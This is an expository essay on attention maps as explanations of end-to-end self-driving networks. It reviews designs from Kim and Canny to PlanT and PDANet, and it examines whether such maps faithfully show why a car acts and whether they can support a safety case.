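# Top-down attention as an explanation of self-driving decisions, and what supports the claim

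## Driving networks, attention maps and the claim under test

An attention map is an image laid over a road scene, with bright areas marking the parts that a self-driving car's neural network weighted most heavily when computing the car's next move. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, offered such maps as explanations of what the car does. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, propose a new attention-based model as explainable and criticize earlier methods for "flawed reasoning and unreliable metrics". In some networks the weighting also depends on the car's goal, so the same junction can produce different maps for turning left and going straight on. Researchers call this "top-down" attention. It remains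 an open question whether the weights explain the car's action, and whether such an explanation can count as evidence that the car is safe.

### Learning to drive from recordings

Engineers long built self-driving software as a line of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Anyone who wants to know why such a car braked can inspect what passed between the modules, for example the list of detected vehicles. The drawback, according to Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, is that errors accumulate from one module to the next. An end-to-end driving model replaces the line with one neural network, trained as a single piece to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. (Some recent designs keep recognisable perception and planning stages inside the single network, which makes inspection somewhat easier.)

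Most of these networks learn by imitation. Engineers record someone driving and pair each camera frame with what the driver did. The network computes its own answer for the frame, and a training program measures the gap between the two and adjusts the network's parameters to shrink it. Kim and Canny's network predicted only steering, expressed as the inverse of the car's turning radius. Its training error was essentially the sum of |u − û| over a run of frames, where u is the driver's value and û the network's. Kim and Canny had more than 1.2 million frames, about 16 hours of driving. Newer models more often output a short list of waypoints, which are coordinates the car should reach at set times in the future (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*). The driver can also be a program. PlanT 2.0, a planning network that will come up repeatedly,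 learned from 500,000 scenes in which a rule-based program drove a simulated car.

An error of this form rewards the network for matching the driver's action, whether or not it does so for the driver's reasons. Suppose the recorded drivers always slow down at roadworks, and the roadworks always have both cones and a lorry with flashing lights. A network can match the drivers perfectly by responding to the lights alone, and the fault will show only when cones appear without a lorry. Researchers call this shortcut learning or causal confusion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) treats it as an inherent and unsolved weakness of imitation-trained driving models.

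Inspecting the network's internal states for such faults reveals little. Kim and Canny's network turns an image of 80 by 160 pixels into 200 lists of 64 numbers each, and computes the steering from those. Training can arrange these numbers in any way that lowers the error, so no single number need represent "distance to the car ahead". Kim and Canny call such internal states "cryptic". *Deep Learning based Computer Vision Methods for Complex Traffic Environments Perception* (2022) adds that scale is also a problem, because the representations depend on millions or billions of parameters. Engineers can force a middle layer to consist of readable quantities, such as lane curvature and distances to other vehicles, but Kim and Canny report that control accuracy fell by 40% or more in one earlier system that did this.

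*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) gives two practical reasons for wanting a readable quantity inside the network. Nobody can test a car in every situation, and training optimises something different from what people want on the road. Attention seemed to offer a readable quantity, and Kim and Canny found that adding it did not make the steering worse.

### Attention as a computation

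In a neural network, attention is a way of weighting some inner vectors (lists of numbers) more than others before passing them on. Kim and Canny's 200 vectors correspond to the cells of a grid, 20 cells wide and 10 high, laid over the image. Call the vectors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with n = 200. Let h be a further vector that serves as the network's memory of earlier frames. A small sub-network f, which learns its parameters along with everything else, turns each cell's vector and the memory into a single number, the score:

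eᵢ = f(xᵢ, h)

Scores can be of any size and can be negative. A function by the name of softmax converts them into positive weights that sum to one:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

Here exp is the exponential function, i is the number of the cell in question, and αᵢ is that cell's attention weight. In the usual form of attention the network then takes a weighted sum,

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

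and later layers compute the action from y. Kim and Canny skipped the addition and kept the 200 weighted vectors side by side, because this improved their predictions. The second input to f deserves notice. Here it holds only memory, but a designer can put a turn command or a planned path in the same place, and the scores will then depend on the goal.

If three cells have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding ten to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. An attention weight therefore measures a cell's score relative to the other cells in that frame, and the weights sum to one whether the frame shows an empty road or a crowded junction.

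The weight also doesn't measure how much a part of the input affects the steering. A large αᵢ multiplied by a vector of tiny numbers adds little to y, and later layers can cancel what it does add. In Kim and Canny's network, the steering depends on the memory h as well as on y, so something that left the picture a second ago can still affect the steering without appearing on the current map. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) distinguishes how strongly information from one part of the input gets mixed into the output's representation, which the weight measures, from how much the output would change without that part. Researchers have long disputed whether the two go together in practice, starting in research on language.

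PlanT 2.0 is a transformer, a newer type of network, and its input is a list of objects instead of an image. Its weights therefore attach to road users (vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians) rather than grid cells. It computes attention in eight layers, each with eight "heads" working in parallel, so it produces 64 separate tables of weights for a single scene.

Turning attention weights into a map requires further choices. Kim and Canny enlarge their 10-by-20 grid eightfold, blur it and lay it over the image as a heat map, so 200 numbers colour 12,800 pixels. The blurring creates the soft outline that seems to follow the shape of a parked car. Each cell's vector also draws on a patch of the image wider than the cell, so the position is approximate. For a transformer, researchers also have to choose how to merge the tables of weights. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried using the last layer alone, summing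 over all layers and heads, and multiplying the weights through the layers. These three methods do not always highlight the same road users.

*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding plain attention of this sort to ChauffeurNet, an existing driving network, produced "vague and verbose" maps and made the model no easier to interpret. Kim and Canny, by contrast, concluded that attention heat maps are suitable "explanations" of a driving network (the quotation marks are theirs). But they also noticed that the network attended to trees and bushes where road signs often stand, and they added a second stage to remove bright patches that had no effect on the steering.

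### Top-down and bottom-up

The term "top-down" comes from psychology, and the review *The Unified Instinct of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Attention* (2024) traces the underlying distinction to William James in 1890. The scene itself draws bottom-up attention, through contrast or sudden movement, while top-down attention follows from what the person is trying to do. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, report that drivers check the speedometer more often when the experimenter prioritizes holding a speed over following another car, and that they miss changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs. Psychologists disagree about where the boundary lies. Theeuwes (2018), in *Visual Selection*, reserves "top-down" for slow, deliberate shifts and puts the influence of habit and past reward in a separate category.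 Gaspelin and Luck (2018), in *"Top-down" Does Not Mean "Voluntary"*, answer that the word has traditionally covered any influence of context, learning or expectation, deliberate or not. Neither usage suits a network well. Deliberate shifts have no clear counterpart there, and the broad usage would make all of a network's attention top-down, because learning shaped the function that produces its attention scores. For driving models, it is more useful to call attention top-down only when a goal, task or intention steers it.

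### What a test has to separate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing software, separates two qualities of explanations that researchers often run together. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to people. If a car brakes because of a painted stop line but the heat map highlights a pedestrian on the kerb, the map is plausible but unfaithful. Asking people whether a map seems sensible can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision wouldn't need the map. But a heat map is in effect a claim about which parts of the input mattered most, and an experimenter can test it by erasing those parts and seeing how the output changes. Deliberately changing the input or the network's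 internal state in this way is called an intervention.

Tests of driving models also come in two kinds. An open-loop test replays a recording and compares the action the model proposes for each frame with what the driver did. The model's actions don't affect the frames that follow. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator such as CARLA, the model's action moves the car and so changes what the model receives next. The difference matters a good deal for imitation learning, because one small steering error can bring the car to a position that the recorded driver never reached and the network wasn't trained on, and the errors compound from there. Xu and colleagues report that good scores on recorded data often don't lead to good performance in actual driving.

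### From the map to a claim about safety

The reasoning that leads from an attention map to a conclusion about safety needs four premises.

1. What the map marks is what moved the output.
2. Knowing where the model attended tells us why it acted.
3. People draw correct conclusions from the map.
4. All this holds in the rare situations that decide safety.

The map can therefore support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

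None of the premises has to hold without exception. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation of a neural network, and instead ask when a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input. An engineer looking for faults can use a map that often misleads, as long as it sometimes reveals something worth checking, but a safety assessor needs to know how often and where it misleads.

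Premise 1 is doubtful if deleting brightly marked vehicles from scenes leaves the planned path unchanged, or if deleting unmarked ones changes it. Evidence from human drivers gives some reason for caution about this premise, although it proves nothing about networks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe "looked but failed to see" accidents, in which a driver's gaze falls on an approaching motorcycle and the driver pulls out in front of it anyway.

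Premise 2 can fail even when the map is faithful. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), discussing Kim and Canny, objects that a heat map shows which features are important to the model but not why. For example, two networks might both slow down for a cyclist and both correctly mark the cyclist, though one responds to the risk of a collision and the other has learned from its recordings that cyclists mostly appear on slow streets. The maps would not distinguish the two networks on a slow street, but the networks might behave very differently when a cyclist appears on a fast road. Cases like this, where the same map accompanies different reasons for a decision, would be evidence against the premise.

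Premise 3 concerns the people who look at the map. Zablocki notes that these maps show where the model looks, but that somebody must still interpret them. The premise would be weaker if people who had studied a car's maps predicted its next action no better than people who had not, or if they missed a fault that the maps should have helped them find. An unfaithful map does the most harm here when it is also plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on software to predict reoffending and believes its explanation. An assessor of self-driving cars could be misled in the same way.

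Premise 4 would fail if maps that are accurate on ordinary stretches of road became unreliable at difficult junctions, in bad weather or around unusual events. Evidence is also hardest to get in these situations, because recordings of normal driving contain few dangerous moments. Kim and Canny's 16 hours of driving were mostly on highways in clear daylight, and they left out every frame in which the car was moving at less than one metre per second. Their network did not control the brakes. Their maps may be evidence about keeping to a lane, but they provide little evidence about emergencies, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars.

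## What makes attention "top-down" in a driving model

Attention becomes top-down when the function that scores each image cell xᵢ also receives the goal:

eᵢ = f(xᵢ, g)

The vector g is the conditioning signal, which may encode a turn command, a sentence or the car's planned path. Some networks learn their weighting from records of where human drivers look. The idea was familiar by 2020, when *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* described attention that depends on additional sources of information.

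A goal can enter the scores and still have no effect on the attention map. If training produces scores of the form a(xᵢ) + b(g), where the first term depends only on the cell and the second only on the goal, a new goal shifts every score equally and leaves the weights unchanged. To alter the map, the goal has to change the differences between cells' scores, for example by raising the scores on the left of the image more than those on the right. Designers make this possible by multiplying the goal with the cell's vector, or by training a separate scoring function for each goal.

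The goal can also affect the action without passing through the attention weights. In most of the models below, the later layers, which compute the action, also receive the goal signal directly. The attention map then shows at most part of the goal's effect.

### A query from the network's own memory

A clear early version of the design comes from video games. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, adapted it from networks that caption images and answer questions about them. They trained networks at DeepMind to play 57 Atari games by trial and error, with the game score as the reward. At each step the network does the following:

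1. A vision network divides the current frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations and computes two vectors for each, a key kᵢ for matching and a value vᵢ to pass on. It appends a fixed code for the location's position to both.
2. A second network, which has a memory, produces four query vectors from its state at the previous step.
3. For each query q, the score of a location is the inner product q·kᵢ (multiply the matching entries and add them up), and softmax turns the scores into weights.
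4. The network adds up the values using those weights and sends the four sums to the memory network, which chooses the next move.

Mott and colleagues call the attention top-down because step 2 does not use the current frame. But this is a borderline case. Each of their main networks learned a single game, so the task never changed and only the state of play varied from step to step. The memory also consists largely of what the network took from earlier frames. If using memory is enough to make attention top-down, then Kim and Canny's attention is top-down too, since its scores also depend on memory. It seems more sensible to call a query from memory top-down only to the extent that the memory holds something like an intention, such as an overtaking manoeuvre in progress.

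Mott and colleagues tested whether the top-down part was useful. They trained two more agents on seven games, one with a fixed query and one that weighted each location by the size of its key, so that memory could not steer the attention in either. They report significant drops in performance on six of the seven games, but their table of final scores supports only five. In Seaquest, the fixed query did far better than the top-down one. Enduro, the only driving game in the comparison, provides no evidence that top-down queries help, because all three agents scored about 275% on a scale where 100% is a human player's score. Two other networks without this attention also reached about 275%, so the game may have a score ceiling.

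Mott and colleagues claim that their agent is interpretable because its attention maps allow "direct observation of the information used by the agent". In Enduro, one map scans the horizon and then follows approaching cars, while another stays on a patch of road in front of the player's car and acts as a tripwire. Two checks support the claim. When the experimenters pasted a fish into Seaquest at a time and place that never occurred in training, the agent attended to it and fired. When they deleted every attention weight smaller than a tenth of the largest one, scores in four games stayed between 88% and 116% of their earlier level, which is roughly within the margin of error. The second check shows that the agent can do without the dim parts of the map, but not that all the bright parts matter. Mott and colleagues accept that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision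 making".

### A route command

A self-driving car normally has an explicit goal, because a navigation system supplies the route. Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, used four commands: follow the lane, go straight, turn left and turn right. Their network lays 48 overlapping boxes over the camera image in fixed positions, the largest covering half of the image and the smallest an eighth. It computes a vector for each box and joins them into one long vector r. The attention weights for command c are

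α = softmax(r·W_c + b_c)

where W_c and b_c are parameters that belong to that command alone. The network takes the weighted sum of the box vectors, and a further set of layers, also specific to the command, computes the steering angle. The command therefore works like a railway switch, since it selects which of the four branches runs. During training, a frame from a left turn adjusts the left-turn branch and the shared image layers but not the other three branches.

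In the CARLA simulator, the network controlled only the steering of a car that moved at a constant throttle, averaging about 10 km/h. It completed 84% of the test drives, against 69% for a version without attention. The gap was wider, 40% against 18%, in a town that was not used in training, with traffic and pedestrians present. However, the version without attention also lacked the boxes, so part of the gain may come from dividing the image into regions. Both versions had separate branches for the commands, so the comparison doesn't test whether making the attention top-down improved the driving.

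Cultrera and colleagues argue that separate branches make the model more explainable, because an engineer can draw a different map for each command. They support this with example scenes in which the left-turn branch weights the left of the image and the right-turn branch weights the right. In a side experiment, they removed the 32 smallest boxes. The maps became much coarser, but the success rate on a subset of the tests fell by only 2.5 points on average, so much of the detail that made the maps readable was of little use for driving.

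### Language

Route commands cover only a few situations, and a passenger may want to tell the car something else. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) built a network that takes advice in ordinary English. They used 5,675 clips of about 20 seconds each, mostly from urban driving near San Francisco Bay. Annotators took a driving instructor's point of view and described what the driver was doing and what the driver should pay attention to. Descriptions of the driver's actions became instructions, such as "Go straight and stop at an intersection", and descriptions of what to pay attention to became hints, such as "there is a pedestrian crossing".

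Kim and colleagues call the instructions top-down and the hints bottom-up. Hints describe the scene, but they also condition the network as much as instructions do, because they enter it as words from outside and specify what to look for.

A language network compresses the advice sentence into a vector u. The attention scores depend on each cell's vector and on the controller's memory, as in Kim and Canny's network, and the advice reaches them only indirectly, through that memory. The advice affects the action more directly, because the network multiplies the weighted cell vectors by u, entry by entry, and computes speed and steering from the result. Kim and colleagues chose this design because they thought attention maps might not be enough to convey an instruction like "go straight". They therefore expected some of an instruction's influence to bypass the map.

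Without advice, the median error was 3.98 km/h for speed and 3.92 degrees for the steering wheel. Hints reduced these to 3.28 km/h and 3.78 degrees. Instructions reduced the steering error further, to 3.53 degrees, but raised the speed error to 4.25 km/h, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that all the versions with advice did better. Some of the gain from instructions is unsurprising because the annotators had watched what the driver did, so an instruction to turn left reveals part of the answer.

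In this design, the maps are meant to show passengers that the car has taken up their advice. The evidence that they do so consists of example heat maps, where the network with advice puts more weight on things like traffic cones or a car pulling out.

In the network of Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Reason induced visual attention for explainable autonomous driving*, the sentence comes from the network itself. It writes out reasons why the car can't turn, one word at a time, and the sentence so far guides its attention for the next word. If h is the state of the language network after the previous word, and x holds the image vectors, the map for the next word is

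A = softmax(x·h / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. Every word gets its own map. A fixed rule then converts the reasons into a decision. If the network has written "obstacles on the left lane", "no lane on the left" or "solid line on the left", the car cannot turn left, and three matching reasons rule out a right turn. The network does no steering.

Chen and colleagues tested the network on 4,985 images and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network gives wrong answers or misses correct ones. The best version scored 0.54 for reasons and 0.92 for decisions, partly because any one of three reasons is enough to forbid a turn. A network that gives "solid line" as the reason when the actual obstacle is a parked car still reaches the correct decision. Premise 2 of the safety argument fails in this case because the reason is wrong, even though the decision is right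 and the map may well be bright in the right area.

The maps did reveal a fault in the network, which put weight on most of the vehicles nearby, including ones too far away to block the car. Chen and colleagues concluded that it had no concept of distance. They also noticed that the maps for "left" and for "right" were bright on both sides of the road, and they suggest that the network understands each direction by contrast with the other. A simpler possibility is that the word being written has little effect on where the weight goes, and example maps aren't enough to tell which is right. It's also debatable whether a goal steers this attention at all. The language network starts from an average of the image's features and receives no instruction, so the signal guiding its attention is closer to the memory in the Atari agents than to a route command.

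### What replaced these designs

Newer planners tend to merge the command into a shared network instead of keeping a branch for each command. In *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li and Cui, 2024), the network first combines several camera images into a grid of features that represents the surroundings from above. The command adjusts these features. Sixteen attention functions then each produce a map over the adjusted grid and use it to condense the grid into a single vector, called a token. The planner uses only these 16 tokens. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the model's average distance from the human driver's path was 27.2% lower than that of UniAD, an earlier end-to-end model, and its collision rate was 51.6% lower. These results were open-loop, but the model also did well in the CARLA simulator.

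Li and Cui compare their token selection to human attention, but its main purpose is speed. The planner also uses the command a second time, at the end, when it computes one path for every possible command and picks the one that matches. The car could therefore still turn left when told to, even if all 16 maps ignored the command. The maps may not differ much even from each other, since *NTR* (2026), a paper on planners of this general type, reports that their tokens tend to be redundant and to have highly overlapping attention patterns.

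Driving models that take language input are now mostly vision-language-action models. These process text and camera images in one network, so they do not need a separate sentence encoder like the one Kim and colleagues built.

### The view from above, and the case for sparse maps

Driving researchers also use "top-down" to mean a view from directly overhead, as on a street map, which has nothing to do with goals. *Attentional Bottleneck*, the 2020 paper by Jinkyu Kim and Mayank Bansal of Waymo that found plain attention unhelpful in ChauffeurNet, uses the term this way. ChauffeurNet receives overhead drawings instead of camera images. Each covers an area of 80 by 80 metres, with separate layers for the lanes, speed limits, traffic lights, other road users, the car's own position and its intended route. Because the route is one of the layers, a goal could influence the attention scores, and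 the model might be top-down in both senses. But the paper's altered scenes don't test this, because they remove vehicles or change traffic lights without changing the route.

Kim and Bansal wanted to force the network to be selective, so they built in a bottleneck. Their model computes attention weights on a 50 by 50 grid, multiplies each cell's vector by its weight, attaches a code for the position, and after further processing pools everything into a single vector z. Because one vector can't hold the whole scene, training should favour weights that pick out what is useful for planning. Road layout was hard to compress this way, and forcing it through the bottleneck either spread the attention out or made the driving worse. They therefore gave the planner a second, uncompressed route for dense information such as lane geometry. With both routes, the predicted path was slightly closer to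 the human driver's than the original ChauffeurNet's was, whereas plain attention had moved it further away.

They measured how concentrated a map is by its entropy:

S(α) = −(α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + … + αₙ log αₙ)

Weights spread evenly over the grid's 2,500 cells have an entropy of about 7.8 (using natural logarithms), while weights shared equally by four cells have an entropy of about 1.4. According to *Attentional Bottleneck*, maps with low entropy are easier to interpret because a viewer can connect each bright spot to a particular object, such as a stop sign or a parked vehicle.

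That is reasonable as a claim about legibility. But entropy depends only on the weights, not on where they fall. Moving the weights from four cells on a stop sign to four cells of empty pavement would leave the entropy unchanged, so a low value can't show that the map is faithful. The map also doesn't cover the second route into this model's planner. If the car slows for a sharp bend because of the lane geometry, the cause may not appear on the map.

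Another difficulty is that a cell's vector contains information from well outside the cell. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in text classifiers in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* They replaced softmax with functions that can set many weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights singled out certain internal vectors, but each vector drew on many words, so the weights did not point to a few influential words. On film reviews, attention matched the measured importance of words less closely as it became sparser. The measures of importance are imperfect, and Meister and colleagues note that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparseness helpful by a different measure. ChauffeurNet is not a text classifier, but its image layers also mix information from a wide area before the attention step, so the same problem could arise there.

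Sparseness can be useful when researchers combine it with a separate causal test, because it reduces the number of components they have to check. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how one feature influences a sparse network's output and finds that five attention components carry 80% of the measured influence. The same analysis of an ordinary dense network took more computation and gave a much more complicated picture.

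Training can also make an attention map look clear. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) compares two networks that both brake correctly for a pedestrian in CARLA. The first, CIL++, produces maps that "lack explainability". The second, trained with an extra penalty that pushed its attention towards chosen classes of object, produces clear maps. An observer who judged the networks by their maps would trust the second more, although both made the same decision.

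Kim and Bansal describe failure cases that show the limits of their attention maps. In one, the map leaves out the oncoming lanes at an intersection. They say that either the driving model failed to attend to the right things or the map failed to explain what the model did. An engineer would need to know which, because only the first is a driving fault, and the map's sparseness doesn't help to distinguish them.

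### A map that ignores the command

If an engineer changes the command from "turn left" to "turn right" on the same frame and the attention map doesn't change, is the attention still top-down?

In some scenes, the attention map should stay the same when the command changes. If a child is standing in the road ahead, the network should give the child a large weight whatever the route. At an open junction, however, left and right turns involve different lanes and different conflicts with traffic, so an identical map would be suspicious. One unchanged map therefore proves little, and it is more useful to examine scenes where the command should make a difference.

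A later study by the Florence group that built the four-branch network describes a similar case. In *Explaining autonomous driving with visual attention and end-to-end trainable region proposals*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) pooled the five most heavily weighted boxes per frame over 74,000 frames. The network with fixed boxes gave more weight to the right side of the road under all four commands. The pooled maps differed more by command in a second network, which learns where to place its boxes. They highlighted the horizon and pavements for following the lane, and the centre line for going straight. The fixed-box result is hard to reconcile with the example scenes from 2020, where left and right turns drew the weight to opposite sides. Pooling might hide differences visible in single frames, or the examples might be unrepresentative.

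Averaged over the test conditions, the network whose pooled maps hardly responded to the command completed about 84% of its drives, compared with about 85% for the other network. This is possible because each command also has its own steering layers after the attention step, and those layers can produce a left or right turn from the same weighted boxes.

Kim and colleagues went further and trained their advice-taking network to produce similar maps with and without advice. If αᵢ is a cell's weight with advice and αᵢ′ its weight without, they added a penalty proportional to

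D = α₁ log(α₁/α₁′) + α₂ log(α₂/α₂′) + … + αₙ log(αₙ/αₙ′)

which is zero when the two maps are identical. The aim was sensible: a car should watch for pedestrians even when no passenger mentions them. With the penalty, the median speed error in the absence of advice fell from 3.55 to 3.36 km/h. But it works against the other purpose of the maps, which was to show passengers that their advice had been taken. The better the network learns this lesson, the less a passenger can tell from the map whether the car has registered the advice. (In Kim and colleagues' examples some difference remained.)

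If the attention map doesn't change with the command at junctions where the command should matter, the attention is top-down only in the network's architecture. The map can't explain why the car turned left and not right, because it is the same for both turns. It may still correctly show which parts of the scene the network used for both.

An engineer could also use D as a test by computing it for the same frame under two commands, at junctions and on open road, and checking whether it is larger at junctions. Cultrera and colleagues show attention maps for the same scene under different commands, but they don't measure how much the weights differ. Even a large D would not be conclusive, because four branches that learn separately will probably end up with different attention weights anyway, and the later layers could produce the turns without using that difference.

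## Attention to road users, steered by the planned path

A left-turn command is the same at every junction. A planned path is more specific because it gives the car's position over the next few seconds, and so determines which other road users the car might meet. In December 2024, Fu and colleagues published the Prediction-Driven Attention Network (PDANet) in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*. The network is conditioned on a path and distributes attention among detected road users instead of image cells.

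PDANet first predicts the car's own path, then uses that path to redistribute attention among the road users, and finally outputs an action and reasons for it. Because the network predicts the path itself, the goal that guides its attention may be wrong. When a route command guides attention instead, an engineer knows the goal in advance and can check the attention map against it.

### A junction with three road users

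Suppose a car approaches a junction where there is another car ahead, a pedestrian on the crossing to the left, and a parked car. The scores below are invented, but softmax turns them into weights as it would in a real network.

| Road user | Score, going straight | Weight | Score, turning left | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Pedestrian on the left crossing | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.84 |
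| Parked car | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |

The left turn would take the car over the crossing, so it makes sense that most of the weight moves to the pedestrian. The parked car's weight also falls by more than half, although its score hasn't changed. Someone comparing the two maps could wrongly conclude that the turn made the parked car less important to the network.

The same thing happens when a new road user appears. If a cyclist with a score of 3 joins the left-turn scene, the pedestrian's weight drops from 0.84 to 0.46, though nothing about the pedestrian has changed. Ratios between weights are safer to compare than single weights. The pedestrian has about 7.4 times the weight of the car ahead with or without the cyclist.

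### How PlanT attends to whole vehicles

The idea of attaching weights to whole road users is older than PDANet. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), in *PlanT*, built the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list instead of an image. It works as follows:

1. Each vehicle within 30 metres becomes a row of six numbers, which give its position (two numbers), orientation, width, length and speed. The next two segments of the route have the same format, with their order along the route in place of speed.
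2. The network converts each row into a vector and adds a code for its type, vehicle or route. It also adds one extra vector to the list, which starts out the same in every scene and collects information from the others.
3. In several layers of attention, every vector draws on all the others.
4. A decoder takes the final state of the collecting vector, together with the colour of the next traffic light, and computes four waypoints.

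To rank the vehicles by relevance, Renz and colleagues add up the weights that the collecting vector gives to each vehicle across all layers and heads.

The route is on the list, so it can steer the attention, but only after the first layer. In that layer, the collecting vector hasn't yet drawn on anything in the scene, so the ratio between its weights for two vehicles depends only on those vehicles and is the same for any route. From the second layer on, the collecting vector contains information about the route, and the ratio can change with it. The summed weights mix attention from the first layer with attention from later layers.

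PlanT also learns to predict where the other vehicles will be at the next moment. It computes these predictions from the vehicles' own vectors, so the collecting vector can still concentrate on the few vehicles that matter for the car's path. Otherwise, the prediction task could have made PlanT's attention less selective, because, as *Attentional Bottleneck* points out, a network has to attend to every object to predict what they will all do.

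On a CARLA benchmark of long routes with dense traffic, PlanT reached a driving score of 81, a figure that combines how much of the route the car completed with the infractions it committed. The rule-based program it had learned from scored 77, as did a comparison network that received the same information as an image. PlanT's score varied by about 6.5 points between runs, so it may not really be better than either. Still, the list did no visible harm to the driving. In these runs, however, PlanT read the vehicles' exact positions from the simulator. When Renz and colleagues connected it to a perception network working from cameras and laser sensors, the score fell to 58, which was still about ten points above the best earlier system of that kind. (The perception network also covered a smaller area around the car.)

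### Why a list is easier to check than a heat map

Someone reading a heat map has to decide which object a bright patch belongs to, which is hard when the patch covers both a cyclist and the van behind, or when most of the scene is bright. In PlanT, each vehicle has its own row in the list, and the weight is attached to that row. An engineer can therefore rank the vehicles by weight, or search thousands of scenes for those where the top-ranked vehicle was behind the self-driving car.

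A list also makes interventions cleaner, because deleting a row leaves a list that could have come from a real scene with one vehicle fewer. Deleting a car from a photograph means painting in the road behind it, and the network may react to the painted area. Renz and colleagues also tested PlanT's rankings by hiding from the rule-based program every vehicle except the one PlanT ranked highest.

Mistakes are also easy to see. Renz and colleagues show a scene in which PlanT gives the most attention to a vehicle close behind the self-driving car and misses the relevant vehicle. A blurred heat map might have been bright over both vehicles and looked reasonable.

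But attention over a list of objects can only give weight to objects on the list. The original PlanT's list contains vehicles and route segments but no pedestrians, so PlanT couldn't represent the junction in the example above. The traffic light reaches the decoder without passing through the attention, so when PlanT stops at a red light with no other traffic around, its attention weights don't show why. If the perception network misses a motorcycle, the list is the same as it would be if the motorcycle weren't there. A heat map over the camera image could still be bright where the motorcycle is.

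As with image cells, by the later layers each vehicle's vector contains information about the others. A large weight on the car ahead may therefore partly reflect the vehicle that car is about to hit.

### BDD-OIA and nu-AR

PDANet outputs reasons as well as actions, so Fu and colleagues scored it on two datasets whose scenes people had already labelled with reasons. The larger is BDD-OIA, which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, made from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. Most driving is uneventful, so they selected 22,924 five-second clips with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each clip with four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: person".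 BDD100K contains few turns, so "turn left" and "turn right" also include lane changes in those directions.

The action labels record what a driver could have done, not what the driver did, and a clip can have several. Xu and colleagues chose this because a single label gives the false impression that only one action was possible. So many of the reasons explain why the car could not do something, for example "solid line on the left".

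Published descriptions of BDD-OIA disagree about how common each reason is. Xu and colleagues list "no lane on the left" as the rarest label, with 150 examples. Hosseini Azad and colleagues give that label 4,514 examples and assign the 150 to "front car turning left". Both tables contain the same numbers in the same order, so the labels in one of them are probably mismatched. The later table, from Hosseini Azad and colleagues, is more plausible because the earlier one lists a rider as the obstacle 5,255 times and a car only 233 times.

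The smaller dataset, nu-AR (short for "nuScenes Actions and Reasons"), comes from *NLE-DM* (Feng, Hua and Sun, 2023), which proposed a network that predicts actions and reasons together. It has 1,502 images from nuScenes, with the same four actions and 21 reasons. Researchers use it to test how well a network trained on BDD-OIA handles scenes from a different source.

More than half of the reason labels in nu-AR (2,325 of 4,336, by Hosseini Azad and colleagues' count) explain why a lane change is impossible, which makes nu-AR an awkward test for attention that follows the planned path. If the car plans to turn left, attention should move away from the right-hand lane, but the network still has to detect "obstacles on the right lane" to predict that label correctly. About 41% of the labels concern missing lanes or solid lines, which are not road users, so a map of attention over road users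 can't show where those reasons came from, even when they are correct.

### The F1 score

Researchers usually score predicted reasons with F1. Let TP be the number of reasons that the network gives and the annotators gave too, FP the number that only the network gives, and FN the number that only the annotators gave. Precision is the share of the network's reasons that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the annotators' reasons that the network found, TP / (TP + FN). F1 combines the two:

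F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose the annotators gave "traffic light", "obstacle: person" and "no lane on the left", and the network gives "traffic light" and "solid line on the left". Then TP = 1, FP = 1 and FN = 2, so F1 is 2/5, or 0.4. A network that listed all 21 reasons would have perfect recall but a precision of 1/7, so its F1 would be 0.25.

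Papers on these datasets report two averages. The overall F1 is the average over images, so common reasons dominate it. The mean F1 is the average over the 21 reasons, so rare reasons count as much as common ones. Two of the reasons have no examples in nu-AR, and Hosseini Azad and colleagues count them as zero, so even a perfect network would have a mean F1 of only about 0.90. "Traffic sign" has two examples, and their network scores zero on it. If it got both images right and raised no false alarms, its mean F1 would rise from 0.347 to about 0.395, a relative gain of nearly 14%.

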